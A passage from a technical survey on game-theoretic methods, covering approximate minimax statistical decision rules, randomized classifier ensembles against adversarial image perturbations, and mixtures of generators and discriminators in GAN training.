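| Bayes rule for a θ of length exactly B | 4.86 | 11.75 | 24.54 |
| Average of 500 Bayes rules | 4.75 | 6.80 | 7.85 |
| Duality gap of the average | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

For B = √10, the rule in the third row is provably minimax, so the slightly lower figure for the average must come from simulation error. No exact minimax rule was known for the larger values of B, and the average beat every alternative there. The small duality gaps are better evidence than the theorem that the average is close to minimax. For B = 2√10 and 500 rounds, the theorem's bound on the excess risk is about 13 even without its constants and logarithms, which is more than the risk of using the raw observation.

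Multiplicative weights can also update nature's strategy. Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, study the one-dimensional version of the problem, in which θ lies between −m and m. They put a fine grid on this interval and raise the probability of grid points where the current Bayes rule has a high risk, estimating each risk from a single simulated observation. Their bound includes the errors from using a grid and from stopping early.

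The natural benchmark is the best linear estimator, which multiplies the observation by a constant. No estimator can reduce its worst-case risk by more than 20%, and the computed estimators reduced it by 6% to 18% for m between 1 and 4. The estimator with the largest reduction took about 45 seconds to compute. For m = 3, running the roughly 2.3 million rounds given by the bound took two hours, although far fewer may be enough. Stopping after 15 minutes lowered the improvement from about 11% to almost 6%.

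Blanchet, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2025) use a similar method for hypothesis tests with several possible null distributions and one alternative. Their method also finds an approximate least favourable prior and a nearly optimal test in finitely many rounds.

### Fictitious play with 10¹³⁶³⁶ rules

Guggenberger and Huang have both players respond. A policymaker has tried two treatments, each on 300 people, and must choose one for everyone else. Each outcome is a success or a failure, so a sample consists of two success counts, one per treatment, and there are 301² = 90,601 possible samples. By symmetry, the decision on one sample determines the decision on its mirror image, with successes and failures exchanged. This leaves 45,300 binary choices and about 10¹³⁶³⁶ rules.

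The policymaker's best response takes only 45,300 comparisons. For each sample, Bayes' rule gives each treatment's expected success rate under nature's current mixture, and the policymaker picks the treatment with the higher rate. Nature's best response comes from a grid search over pairs of success rates, which takes most of the computing time. Storing the mixture over rules requires only the probability of choosing each treatment after each sample.

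The updates follow fictitious play, except that the newest response gets weight 1/(5 + t)^0.7 in round t instead of 1/t. After 2,000 rounds, this weight is almost ten times as large as in ordinary fictitious play, so poor early choices lose influence sooner. Robinson's theorem and a later extension guarantee convergence on the grid for both kinds of weights, but Guggenberger and Huang do not prove how fast the method converges. Instead, they use the duality gap to bound the error in every round, and keep the best rule found so far.

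After 2,000 rounds and 51 minutes, the maximal regret was 0.006939, or about 7 lost successes per 1,000 people. The exact minimax value in this case is 0.006940. The computed figure is slightly lower, presumably because the grid misses the exact worst case.

The solution also covers outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1. The policymaker recodes each outcome y as a success with probability y and as a failure otherwise, then applies the rule for binary data. This discards information but does not raise the worst-case regret, because nature could have chosen binary outcomes anyway.

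### Hedge over a fixed menu of rules

Sometimes the statistician wants to choose among a few rules that people already use. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, run Hedge on a menu of I rules. In each round nature picks the parameter that is worst for the current mixture, and each rule's loss is its risk at that parameter. If all risks lie between 0 and M, then with a learning rate of ε/M² the average mixture comes within ε of the best mixture from the menu after

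T = 2M² ln(I)/ε²

rounds, rounded up. Nature may have infinitely many parameters. The sharper regret bound for Hedge, with the learning rate that goes with it, would need only a quarter as many rounds.

When there are many rules to choose from, finding a good mixture can take less work than finding the best single rule. For a million rules, with M = 1 and ε = 0.1, Hedge needs 2,764 searches for a worst-case parameter, while comparing the rules one by one needs a million.

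Aradillas Fernández and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. A policymaker estimates a treatment's effect with a standard error of 1, but the effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the experiment by up to 2. The menu consisted of 500 rules of the form "treat if the estimate exceeds c". After 7,953 rounds, which took about 30 seconds, the mixture's worst-case regret was at most 1.0033. The minimum over all possible rules is 1.

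The main application is choosing where to run an experiment. An earlier trial in Bangladesh's Gaibandha district taught rural families to receive money from relatives in Dhaka by mobile phone. Other researchers later argued that Noakhali or Pabna would have been a better choice of district. Each rule on the menu runs the experiment in one of the three districts and recommends the programme everywhere if the estimated effect is positive. Nature chooses the true effects, which may differ between places only in proportion to how much the places differ in 13 characteristics, such as household income.

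When only the place most similar to Pabna mattered, the solution chose Pabna almost every time. With five places, Pabna's probability fell to about 0.7, and Gaibandha, which was closest to one of the five, received slightly more than 0.2. With all 38 places, Pabna had about 0.6 and Noakhali about 0.1. Choosing a district uniformly at random, a common practice, was generally not close to minimax.

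These probabilities depend on how much the effects are allowed to vary. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues set the limit so that if the true effect in Gaibandha equalled its estimate of 9.2 percentage points, even the least similar place could not have a negative effect. This limit is a judgement about the programme that the algorithm cannot check.

### What a fixed menu leaves out

The guarantee for Hedge compares the mixture only with other mixtures from the same menu. If the menu contains just A and B, the worst-case risk approaches 0.30, and Hedge can't use C to lower it. To bound how much rules outside the menu could help, the statistician can compute a best response to nature's average play. That average approaches (1/2, 1/2), against which the best rule has a Bayes risk of 0.25, so the mixture of A and B is within 0.05 of optimal among all rules. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues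 point out that this bound is always available after a run, but its size can't be known in advance. If the bound is too large, the statistician can add the new Bayes rule to the menu and run Hedge again, which is a double oracle step.

The 500 thresholds lost almost nothing because a mixture of thresholds can make the chance of treatment rise gradually with the estimate, as it does in one of the exact solutions. The menu for Bangladesh has no exact solution to compare it with. Each of its rules makes the same recommendation for every place, which Aradillas Fernández and colleagues acknowledge is probably suboptimal.

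Adding rules step by step avoids this limitation, but only if the statistician can compute Bayes rules. Guggenberger and Huang warn that legal or political restrictions on the rules can make it impossible to choose the best action for each sample separately. Hedge could not be used on their 10¹³⁶³⁶ rules because no computer could store a weight for each one. The number of rounds would be manageable, since it grows with the natural logarithm of the number of rules, which is only about 31,400.

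### Neural networks instead of Bayes rules

Luedtke and colleagues avoid Bayes rules by training a neural network that takes a whole dataset as input and returns an estimate, a prediction rule or a confidence interval. In each round, one version searches for the distribution on which the current procedure does worst, then adjusts the procedure to reduce its risk there. If the risk is convex and the procedure can be any function, the worst-case risk comes within order log(K)/√K of the minimum after K rounds. This theorem does not cover neural networks, whose risk is generally not convex in their weights.

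Another version alternates small improvements to the statistician's procedure with small changes to nature's prior, much like GAN training. It needs neither an exact worst case nor a Bayes rule, and the network can take an existing estimator, such as least squares, as an additional input. But training can stop at a point where neither player gains from a small change, even though a large one would help. The trained network should therefore be tested with a separate search for its worst case. Luedtke and colleagues do this with fine grids or several global optimisers. If the search misses the worst case, it underestimates the procedure's maximum risk.

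Adversarial meta-learning methods can also restrict nature to priors that satisfy known constraints, for example on the average of some quantity. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators* (2020) proves convergence for algorithms of this type. The restriction makes nature a weaker opponent when the statistician has some prior knowledge but not enough to settle on a single prior.

### Drawing a rule by lot

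A minimax mixture may be hard to defend in practice. Two hospitals with identical data could draw different rules and treat their patients differently, and an analyst who dislikes the result of a draw may be tempted to draw again.

In many estimation problems, the statistician can average the rules' outputs instead of picking one rule at random. If the loss is convex, the loss of the average is never larger than the average of the losses. For squared error, the improvement equals the variance of the estimates. Suppose two equally likely rules return 2 and 4 when the truth is 3. Picking one at random gives a loss of 1, while averaging them gives a loss of 0. The averages in Gupta and colleagues' experiments are deterministic estimators of this kind. They note that without convexity, finding a deterministic minimax estimator can be NP-hard even with both search routines available.

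Another option is to use the Bayes rule for the approximate least favourable prior, as Montiel Olea and Zubova do. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with B = 2√10, this rule had a worst-case risk of 7.88, nearly the same as the 7.85 for the average. It works less well when several rules tie as best responses. In the three-rule example, B and C are both best responses to (1/3, 2/3), but their worst-case risks are 0.4 and 0.3, compared with 0.267 for the mixture.

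Treatment decisions can sometimes be averaged too. A policymaker who would treat everyone with probability 0.6 can treat 60% of the population instead, with the same expected regret. Some problems need no randomisation. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) proves that the minimax-regret rule is unique and deterministic in its model of choosing among several treatments after a trial.

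But a researcher who can run only one experiment cannot run 60% of it in Pabna. A lottery may be easier to accept for choosing a site, since random site selection is already standard practice and the calculation only changes the odds.

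## Mixtures of classifiers that resist adversarial examples

An image classifier may face a real opponent, unlike the imagined one in the statistician's game. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the usual tests on small photographs, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which people hardly notice. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, found that such changes cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 88% to zero on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes.

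The adversarial risk of a classifier h, which may be a mixture, is

R(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) ],

where x is an input, y its true label and δ any perturbation within the limit. The probability P covers the draw of a classifier from the mixture. The attacker knows the mixture but not the draw. Robust accuracy is 1 − R(h).

The standard defence is adversarial training, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed and Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed into its usual form. It repeats two steps:

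1. Attack: for each image in a batch, look for a perturbation that raises the current network's loss. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it.
2. Update: adjust the network's weights slightly to lower its loss on the altered images.

In adversarial training, the attack approximates a best response to the latest network, and each update moves the network only a small step towards a best response to that attack. Unlike double oracle and fictitious play, adversarial training keeps no list of earlier networks or attacks, and it returns one network instead of a mixture. The convergence theorems for those two algorithms therefore do not cover it, and it cannot find the best defence if that defence is a mixture.

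### Three points and two classifiers

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues give a small example on a line in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). Half the data are at 0 with a negative label, and a quarter each are at −1 and +1 with a positive label. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. Classifier f₁ labels points to the left of −1/2 as positive, and f₂ does the same for points to the right of 1/2.

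| Points | Share of data | Attacker's move | Classifiers fooled | Error of an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 | 1/2 | to −1 | f₁ only | 1/2 |
| At 0 | 1/2 | to +1 | f₂ only | 1/2 |
| At −1 and +1 | 1/2 | to 0 | both | 1 |

Either classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, while the equal mixture has a risk of ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4. Mixing halves the error at 0, where no single move fools both classifiers, but leaves it at 1 at the other points, where a single move fools both.

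The attacker has to randomise too. If it moved every point at 0 to +1, the classifier player could switch to f₁ and lower the risk to 1/2. If the attacker instead moves these points left or right with equal probability, neither player can gain by switching between the two classifiers or the two directions.

With neural networks, both players have infinitely many pure strategies, so von Neumann's theorem for finite matrices does not apply. Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of play still makes no difference if both players can use mixed strategies and the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. They model the attacker as moving the whole data distribution without moving any point beyond the limit. The distributions the attacker can reach form a convex, compact set, so an optimal attack always exists.

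An optimal mixture of classifiers may not exist. The theorem guarantees one only if the set of network weights is compact and the loss never jumps upwards in the limit as the weights change. The error rate jumps this way when a decision boundary reaches a data point, so for neural networks the theorem generally guarantees only mixtures that are arbitrarily close to optimal. An exact equilibrium does exist when the list of classifiers is finite.

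### A price on every attack

Pinot and colleagues had studied a different attacker a year earlier, one who incurs a penalty λ between 0 and 1 for every point moved. In another version, the penalty depends on the distance. Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by pushing every point towards the decision boundary, even when the attack cannot succeed, and this can produce a trivial equilibrium in pure strategies. Pinot and colleagues prove that no such equilibrium exists with a penalty. The attacker then moves only those points that can cross the boundary. The best response to this attack swaps the labels in the strips on either side of the boundary, which makes a different attack optimal, so training one classifier against one attack cannot reach an equilibrium.

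They also prove that for any classifier h₁, some mixture has a strictly lower risk. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and otherwise uses h₂, the best response to the best attack on h₁. Suppose λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8:

- A correctly classified point near the boundary used to earn the attacker 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Pushing it across now fools h₁ but not h₂, which has the labels swapped there, so the attacker earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
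- A point further away was safe before. The attacker can now push it into the strip where h₂ is wrong, but this earns only 0.2 and costs 0.3.

The theorem requires α to be larger than both λ and 1 − λ. The condition α > 1 − λ makes h₂ so unlikely to be chosen that fooling it alone gains the attacker less than the penalty λ. As λ falls towards zero, α has to approach 1 and the mixture's advantage disappears. The theorem therefore does not cover the attacker in the usual tests, who faces no penalty.

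Pinot and colleagues turned the proof into a method called boosted adversarial training. It trains h₁ by adversarial training, attacks h₁ on every training image, and trains h₂ in the ordinary way on the altered images. This amounts to one round of adding a best response. The mixture in their main results used h₁ 80% of the time. They reported a robust accuracy of 55% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42% and 26% for adversarial training alone. They considered fictitious play impractical on these datasets because of the computation it requires.

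### An attack that missed

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that these gains were an artifact of the attack used in the tests, a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the mixture's average loss.

A test that moves a point in the direction where a mixture's average loss rises fastest can miss adversarial examples. Suppose one linear classifier in the plane has its boundary 0.9 to the right of a point, another has its boundary 0.9 above it, and the attacker can move the point by 1. Moving right fools one classifier and moving up fools the other, so either move makes an equal mixture wrong half the time. But the average loss rises fastest along the diagonal. A diagonal move of length 1 goes only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 up, which fools neither classifier, so the test records the point as safe.

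Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it computes a step intended to fool that classifier, and it keeps the step only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. They trained new mixtures by Pinot and colleagues' method and measured robust accuracy with both attacks:

| Dataset | One network, adversarial training | Mixture, averaged-loss attack | Mixture, new attack |
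|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On every dataset, the mixture was less robust than its first network. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the best probability of using that network, h₁, was 1. Giving the old attack ten random restarts made it slightly weaker, because the perturbation with the highest average loss may not cause the most errors. Another method combines three networks designed to have different weaknesses, and the robust accuracy of its mixture fell from 43.4% to 14.9%.

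Simple arithmetic would have shown that the mixture's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not be 61.1%, as measured. An attacker can fool h₂ on practically every image, since h₂ had no adversarial training, and can fool h₁ on at least 54.3% of them. The mixture uses h₁ with probability 0.9 and h₂ with probability 0.1, so it is right at most 10% of the time on the images where h₁ can be fooled and at most 90% of the time on the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 46.5%. The tests overestimated it because they treated an inexact best response by the attacker as an exact one.

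### When a mixture beats its members

The arithmetic generalises. Suppose two classifiers have adversarial risks r₁ and r₂, and let d be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that if d is larger than the difference between r₁ and r₂, the best mixture gives both classifiers probability 1/2 and has risk

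(r₁ + r₂ − d)/2.

Otherwise the better classifier alone is at least as good as any mixture. If both risks are 0.5 and d = 0.1, mixing lowers the risk to 0.45. If the second risk is 0.65 instead, mixing does not help. An unequal mixture of two classifiers is never the only optimum, which casts further doubt on the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 that looked best under the old attack.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extend this to mixtures of any size:

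risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching-penny gap.

For a single input, the matching-penny gap is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool individually, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that one perturbation can fool at once. In the three-point example, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 at 0 and zero at the other points. The average gap is 1/4, which lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4. A mixture beats the best single classifier exactly when the average gap exceeds the members' average risk minus the lowest risk of any single classifier.

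The gap can be as large as 1. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a single data point with linear classifiers in every direction around it. Each classifier's boundary touches the attacker's range at one place, so the attacker can fool any one of them, but a perturbation that fools one fails against all the others. A mixture spread evenly over all of them therefore has zero risk. Mixing gains nothing, however, when the classifiers have parallel boundaries that differ only in how far out they lie, because one perturbation fools all the classifiers that are vulnerable at a given point.

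### Training networks for the mixture

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if M classifiers have risks r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_M, no mixture of them can have a risk below the smallest of the ratios r_k/k. A mixture of five networks with a risk of 0.5 each could in principle reach 0.1. They designed a training method, BARRE, to get closer to this limit. It starts with an adversarially trained network and adds others one by one. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new network. If the attacks ignored the new network, it would be as easy to fool as Pinot and colleagues' second classifier. The algorithm also periodically recomputes the mixture's probabilities.

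Finding the probabilities is the easier part, at least in theory. For a fixed list of classifiers, the adversarial risk is a convex function of the probabilities, so a method that keeps moving them downhill cannot get stuck. Meunier and colleagues give such a method for L classifiers. If losses are at most 1 and every attack is accurate to within δ, the best mixture found in T rounds is within

2δ + 2√(L/T)

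of the optimum. With five classifiers and exact attacks, getting within 0.05 takes 8,000 rounds, each with an attack on the whole training set. The bound for multiplicative weights would need only about 320. But finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, so δ is usually unknown.

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with a simple alternative, which trains several networks independently by adversarial training and mixes them with optimised probabilities. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, measured with a version of their stronger attack:

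| Network type | One network | Independent networks, mixed | BARRE | Networks in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% | 5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 4 |

So mixing can help, by three to five percentage points. Most of this gain comes from having several robust networks, and the special training adds at most 1.6 points. The gains are far below the theoretical limit because a perturbation that fools one network usually fools similar networks too. These results date from 2023 and involve fairly small networks, so they are a better guide to what mixing adds than to how robust a classifier can be.

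Meunier and colleagues found a gain of just over one point with their mixtures of ResNet-18 networks. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They measured the gain with gradient attacks adapted to mixtures, a kind of test that Dbouk and Shanbhag later found unreliable.

### Boosting over perturbed examples

A defender can also let the networks vote. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) model this as a boosting game in which the example player picks a training example, a wrong label and a perturbation. The classifier player receives 1 if the chosen classifier gives the perturbed example its true label, −1 if it gives the chosen wrong label, and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is the largest margin a vote can achieve on all perturbed training examples at once.

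They prove that the optimal vote resists every allowed attack on the training set exactly when the weak-learning condition of ordinary boosting holds for the perturbed examples. They also prove that no other boosting framework can give this guarantee under a milder condition.

The three-example game from the section on boosting shows how mild the condition is. If its examples are replaced with three perturbations of a single image, each classifier is wrong under a different one. The attacker can then fool any single classifier, but not the majority vote of all three. An earlier framework by Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale counts a classifier as correct on an example only if it is right under every perturbation. None of the three classifiers meets this requirement, so that framework gives no guarantee in this case.

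Zhang and colleagues also broke Pinot and colleagues' defence, independently of Dbouk and Shanbhag. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparison, a vote of four ResNet-18 networks trained by the margin-boosting algorithm had a robust accuracy of 52.2%, almost the same as BARRE's 52.1%. The vote runs all four networks on each image, while BARRE's mixture runs one. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a single larger network, trained adversarially, can match the vote's robustness with the same amount of computation.

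### Two classes or more

With two classes, a deterministic rule can always do at least as well as a mixture. Any threshold t between 0 and 1 turns a mixture into a deterministic rule that answers "positive" whenever the mixture would do so with probability above t. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the mixture's adversarial risk is at least the average adversarial risk of these rules over all t, so at least one of the rules is as good as the mixture. For a mixture of finitely many classifiers, each rule is a weighted vote.

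In the three-point example, the equal mixture answers "positive" with probability 1/2 at −1 and +1 and with probability 0 at 0. A threshold below 1/2 gives a rule with a risk of 1, while a threshold of 1/2 or more gives a rule that always answers "negative", with a risk of 1/2. The average of these two risks is 3/4, which is the risk of the mixture. Always answering "negative" is the best possible defence, because the attacker can move every point to 0, where half the labels are positive and half negative. Mixing f₁ and f₂ helped only because the player had no other classifiers.

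With three classes, a randomized rule can have lower risk under attack than any deterministic rule. In one example, the data points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, each has a different label, and the attacker can move a point by at most 1. The attacker can move any two points to the midpoint between them, but cannot bring all three to the same place. A deterministic rule has to choose one label at each midpoint, so it can protect at most one of the three points, and its risk is at least 2/3. A rule that picks one of the two possible labels at random at each midpoint has a risk of 1/2. With only two labels, two of the corners would share a label, so the label at their midpoint could be correct for both.

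Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study such discrete cases. They identify three structural conditions that the data must satisfy for randomising to help, and construct several distributions on which it significantly lowers the optimal risk. Randomising could in principle also lower the optimal risk for photographs in ten classes, but the measured gains of small mixtures don't establish this, because they may arise only because few classifiers were considered.

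### A fixed point without a mixture

*Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning* presents an idea of Jessica Taylor's in which the learner settles on a single hypothesis h from a convex and compact set. The adversary follows a continuous rule that turns h into a distribution D(h) over examples, with more weight on those where h does badly. The loss is convex in h. Let B(h) be the set of hypotheses with the lowest expected loss on D(h). The learner wants an h in B(h), because it is still optimal after the adversary has responded to it.

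Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. It applies to a rule that assigns each point of a nonempty, compact and convex set a nonempty, convex subset of that set, provided the rule has no sudden jumps of a certain kind. B(h) is convex because the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set. Berge's maximum theorem rules out the jumps, since a small change in h changes D(h) only slightly.

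The proof doesn't show how to find the fixed point, and repeatedly choosing the best response to the latest distribution can fail to reach it. Suppose h is between 0 and 1, one example has loss h² and another has loss (1 − h)², and the adversary's distribution D(h) presents the first with probability h. The best response to D(h) is then 1 − h. A learner that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever and never reaches the fixed point at 0.5.

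A fixed point may not even be a good choice. If the first example's loss is changed to 1 for every hypothesis, the only fixed point is h = 1, where the adversary always presents that example and the loss is 1. At h = 0.5, the expected loss is only 0.625. The learner could reduce this loss on the current distribution, but the adversary would then switch to a distribution that is worse for the learner.

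Meunier and colleagues prove that a single classifier can do as well as a mixture when the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex. But neural networks do not form a convex set, and other researchers have proved that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack. A real attacker may also switch to a quite different perturbation after a tiny change in the classifier, which violates the continuity that Kakutani's theorem requires.

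### How independent are the weaknesses?

A defender can try to enlarge the matching-penny gap by mixing very different defences. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues tested defences that included random image transformations, adversarial training and unusual network designs. On average, an attack made for one defence fooled another only 21.6% of the time. They put a finite list of attacks and defences into a table, solved the resulting game by linear programming, and reported a 37.3% gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 over the single defences they tested.

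Even when adversarial examples transfer poorly between defences, a single perturbation may fool several of them, and an attacker can search for one directly. Rathbun and colleagues built attacks that do this and included them in their game. Their solution is an equilibrium only of a game restricted to the strategies they included, so a new attack could lower its guarantee.

Attacks can also transfer between classifiers at high rates. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content (2025)* cites a 2020 experiment in which attacks made for one text classifier fooled two others with different designs 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning (2025)* proves that if the members of an ensemble fail independently, the chance that a majority vote fails shrinks exponentially with the number of members. If each member fails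 30% of the time, a vote of five fails 16% of the time and a vote of eleven fails 8% of the time. Independence is plausible when the attacker targets one model and the same input is then given to the others, but an attacker who targets the whole ensemble looks for perturbations that make the members fail together.

### Persistent attackers and certificates

All these risks are for a single attempt. If an equal mixture gets an altered image wrong half the time, an attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds at least once with probability 99.9%. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the same image doesn't help. *Distributional Adversarial Loss (2024)* provides a general way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their inputs, while keeping their performance.

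Researchers still propose randomised ensembles, as in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026). After the failure of boosted adversarial training, the harder task is to show that such a defence works against attacks that nobody has tried. One way is to compute a certificate, which proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's answer for a given input. *CEAR* (2026) computes certificates for ensembles by randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, has every network classify them, and combines the results into one answer. The more often the winning class comes up, the larger the perturbations that the certificate covers. If the result is too close, the ensemble abstains. Because the noise is sampled, the certificate holds only with high probability, but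 that probability does not depend on the strength of the attack.

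## Mixtures of generators and discriminators in GAN training

An attacker in the adversarial-examples game starts from a real image and may change it only slightly. The generator in a GAN has no such limit. It is a network G that turns random noise z into a complete data point G(z), such as an image. Its opponent, the discriminator, is a network D that takes a data point x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is real. In the original version, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the payoff is

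V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average is over real data and the second over noise. The discriminator player maximizes V and the generator player minimizes it.

Let p be the distribution of the real data and q that of the generated data. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when p and q are equal. At equilibrium, the generator therefore reproduces the real distribution, the discriminator returns 1/2 everywhere, and the value of the game is −log 4, or about −1.39.

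This equilibrium is in pure strategies, but it assumes that the players can choose any distribution q and any function D. V is linear in q and concave in D, but it generally has neither property as a function of the weights of two neural networks, so a pure equilibrium may not exist. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The real data are split equally among three evenly spaced points on a circle, the generator can produce only one point, and the discriminator is a bump that can be centred anywhere. The discriminator can always move the bump to a real point at least a third of the circle away from the generator's point, and the generator can always move its point to the bump's centre. One player can therefore always do better by moving, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

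A mixture of generators produces each sample with a network drawn at random. Because V is linear in q, the mixture's payoff is the weighted average of its networks' payoffs, as the theory of mixed strategies assumes. A mixture is less necessary for the discriminator because the logarithm is concave, so averaging the outputs of several discriminators gives a payoff at least as high as picking one of them at random.

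### Small steps and forgotten opponents

Standard GAN training alternates between the two networks. It adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V on a batch of real and generated data, then adjusts the generator's weights to lower V. As in adversarial training of classifiers, each update is only a small step towards a best response and overwrites the previous weights.

*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) describes how a discriminator may learn that some region contains only fakes, then forget this once the generator stops producing points there. The generator can then return to that region unhindered.

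A game with payoff xy shows the problem in miniature. Suppose all the real data are at 0, the generator puts all its samples at y, and the discriminator gives a point s the score −xs. The average score of the real data minus that of the generated data is then xy. The discriminator player chooses x to maximise it, the generator player chooses y to minimise it, and x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same time, then

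x becomes x + hy, and y becomes y − hx.

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

so every step leads further away. Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Fictitious GAN*, start at (0.1, 0.1) with h = 0.01. One circuit around the equilibrium then takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by about 3%. A smaller step slows the drift but does not stop it. If the players take turns, so that the generator's step uses the new x, the quantity x² + y² + hxy never changes, and play goes round the same ellipse forever.

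The averages of x and y over a circuit are close to 0, as they were for multiplicative weights in matching pennies. But averaging the weights of neural networks is not the same as mixing the networks, so a player who wants the average strategy generally has to keep the old networks.

### Mode collapse

A mode is a cluster in the data, such as one kind of animal in a set of photographs. In mode collapse, the generator produces samples from only one or a few modes. The game encourages this because the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator D is to put every sample at the point where D is highest.

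Ge and colleagues show that training can alternate forever when each player chooses an exact best response to the other's latest move. Suppose the data are 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. If the generator produces only 0s, the best discriminator returns 0.43 at 0 and 1 at 1, so the generator switches to producing only 1s. The best discriminator then returns 0.2 at 1 and 1 at 0, so the generator switches back to 0s. Neither distribution resembles the data.

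A more capable generator does not necessarily help. Arora and colleagues return to the three points on a circle, now with a discriminator that has three bumps and a generator that can produce three points, so it could match the data perfectly. If all three generated points start together near one real point, the best discriminator has its bumps near the other two real points. One of these gets at least two of the three bumps, so all three generated points move there together. The generator keeps jumping from one real point to another and never covers two at once.

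### MIX+GAN: a small mixture trained by gradients

Arora and colleagues prove that a finite mixture of generators is enough for an approximate equilibrium. If the discriminator has p weights, the number of generators needed for an error of ε is of order

p log(p/ε)/ε²,

leaving out constants that describe how steep the networks and the payoff are. The proof is the sampling argument of Lipton and Young. A discriminator with p weights can take infinitely many forms, but a finite grid of settings approximates them all, and the logarithm of the grid's size is of order p log(p/ε). That logarithm takes the place of ln N in the original formula.

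The main assumption is that, for any point, a single generator can produce almost exactly that point every time. An infinite mixture of such generators can imitate any data. The payoff must also be bounded, which requires a slight change to the logarithm.

This assumption reveals a weakness in the equilibrium. If each generator in the mixture produces one real image, the mixture is a fixed list of images, and a discriminator with p weights cannot tell a long enough list from the full distribution. A small duality gap therefore does not prove that the generator has learned the variety of the data. Arora and colleagues add that training the discriminator on more examples would not fix this, because the limit comes from its size.

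For a discriminator with a million weights and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than 100 million generators. MIX+GAN, the practical method, uses at most about five generators and five discriminators because of the limited memory of a graphics processor. It trains all the networks with gradient steps and updates their probabilities with a form of multiplicative weights. Without an added penalty, the probabilities tended to shrink towards zero.

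Arora and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with the Inception score, which is high when a standard image classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels vary. Real photographs score 11.24. A standard convolutional GAN scored 7.16, and the mixture of five scored 7.72. A single GAN with about five times as many weights scored 7.34, so size accounts for only about a third of the improvement. The experiment supports mixing as a heuristic, but the theorem does not establish whether gradient steps find the equilibrium it describes.

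### AdaGAN: train the next generator on what is missing

Tolstikhin, Gelly and colleagues (2017), in *AdaGAN*, borrow from AdaBoost and add generators one at a time. A round has four steps:

1. Train a discriminator to tell the real data from samples of the current mixture.
2. Give each real example a weight based on the result, with more weight on examples that the mixture rarely produces.
3. Train a new GAN on the weighted data.
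4. Add its generator with probability β, and multiply the old probabilities by 1 − β.

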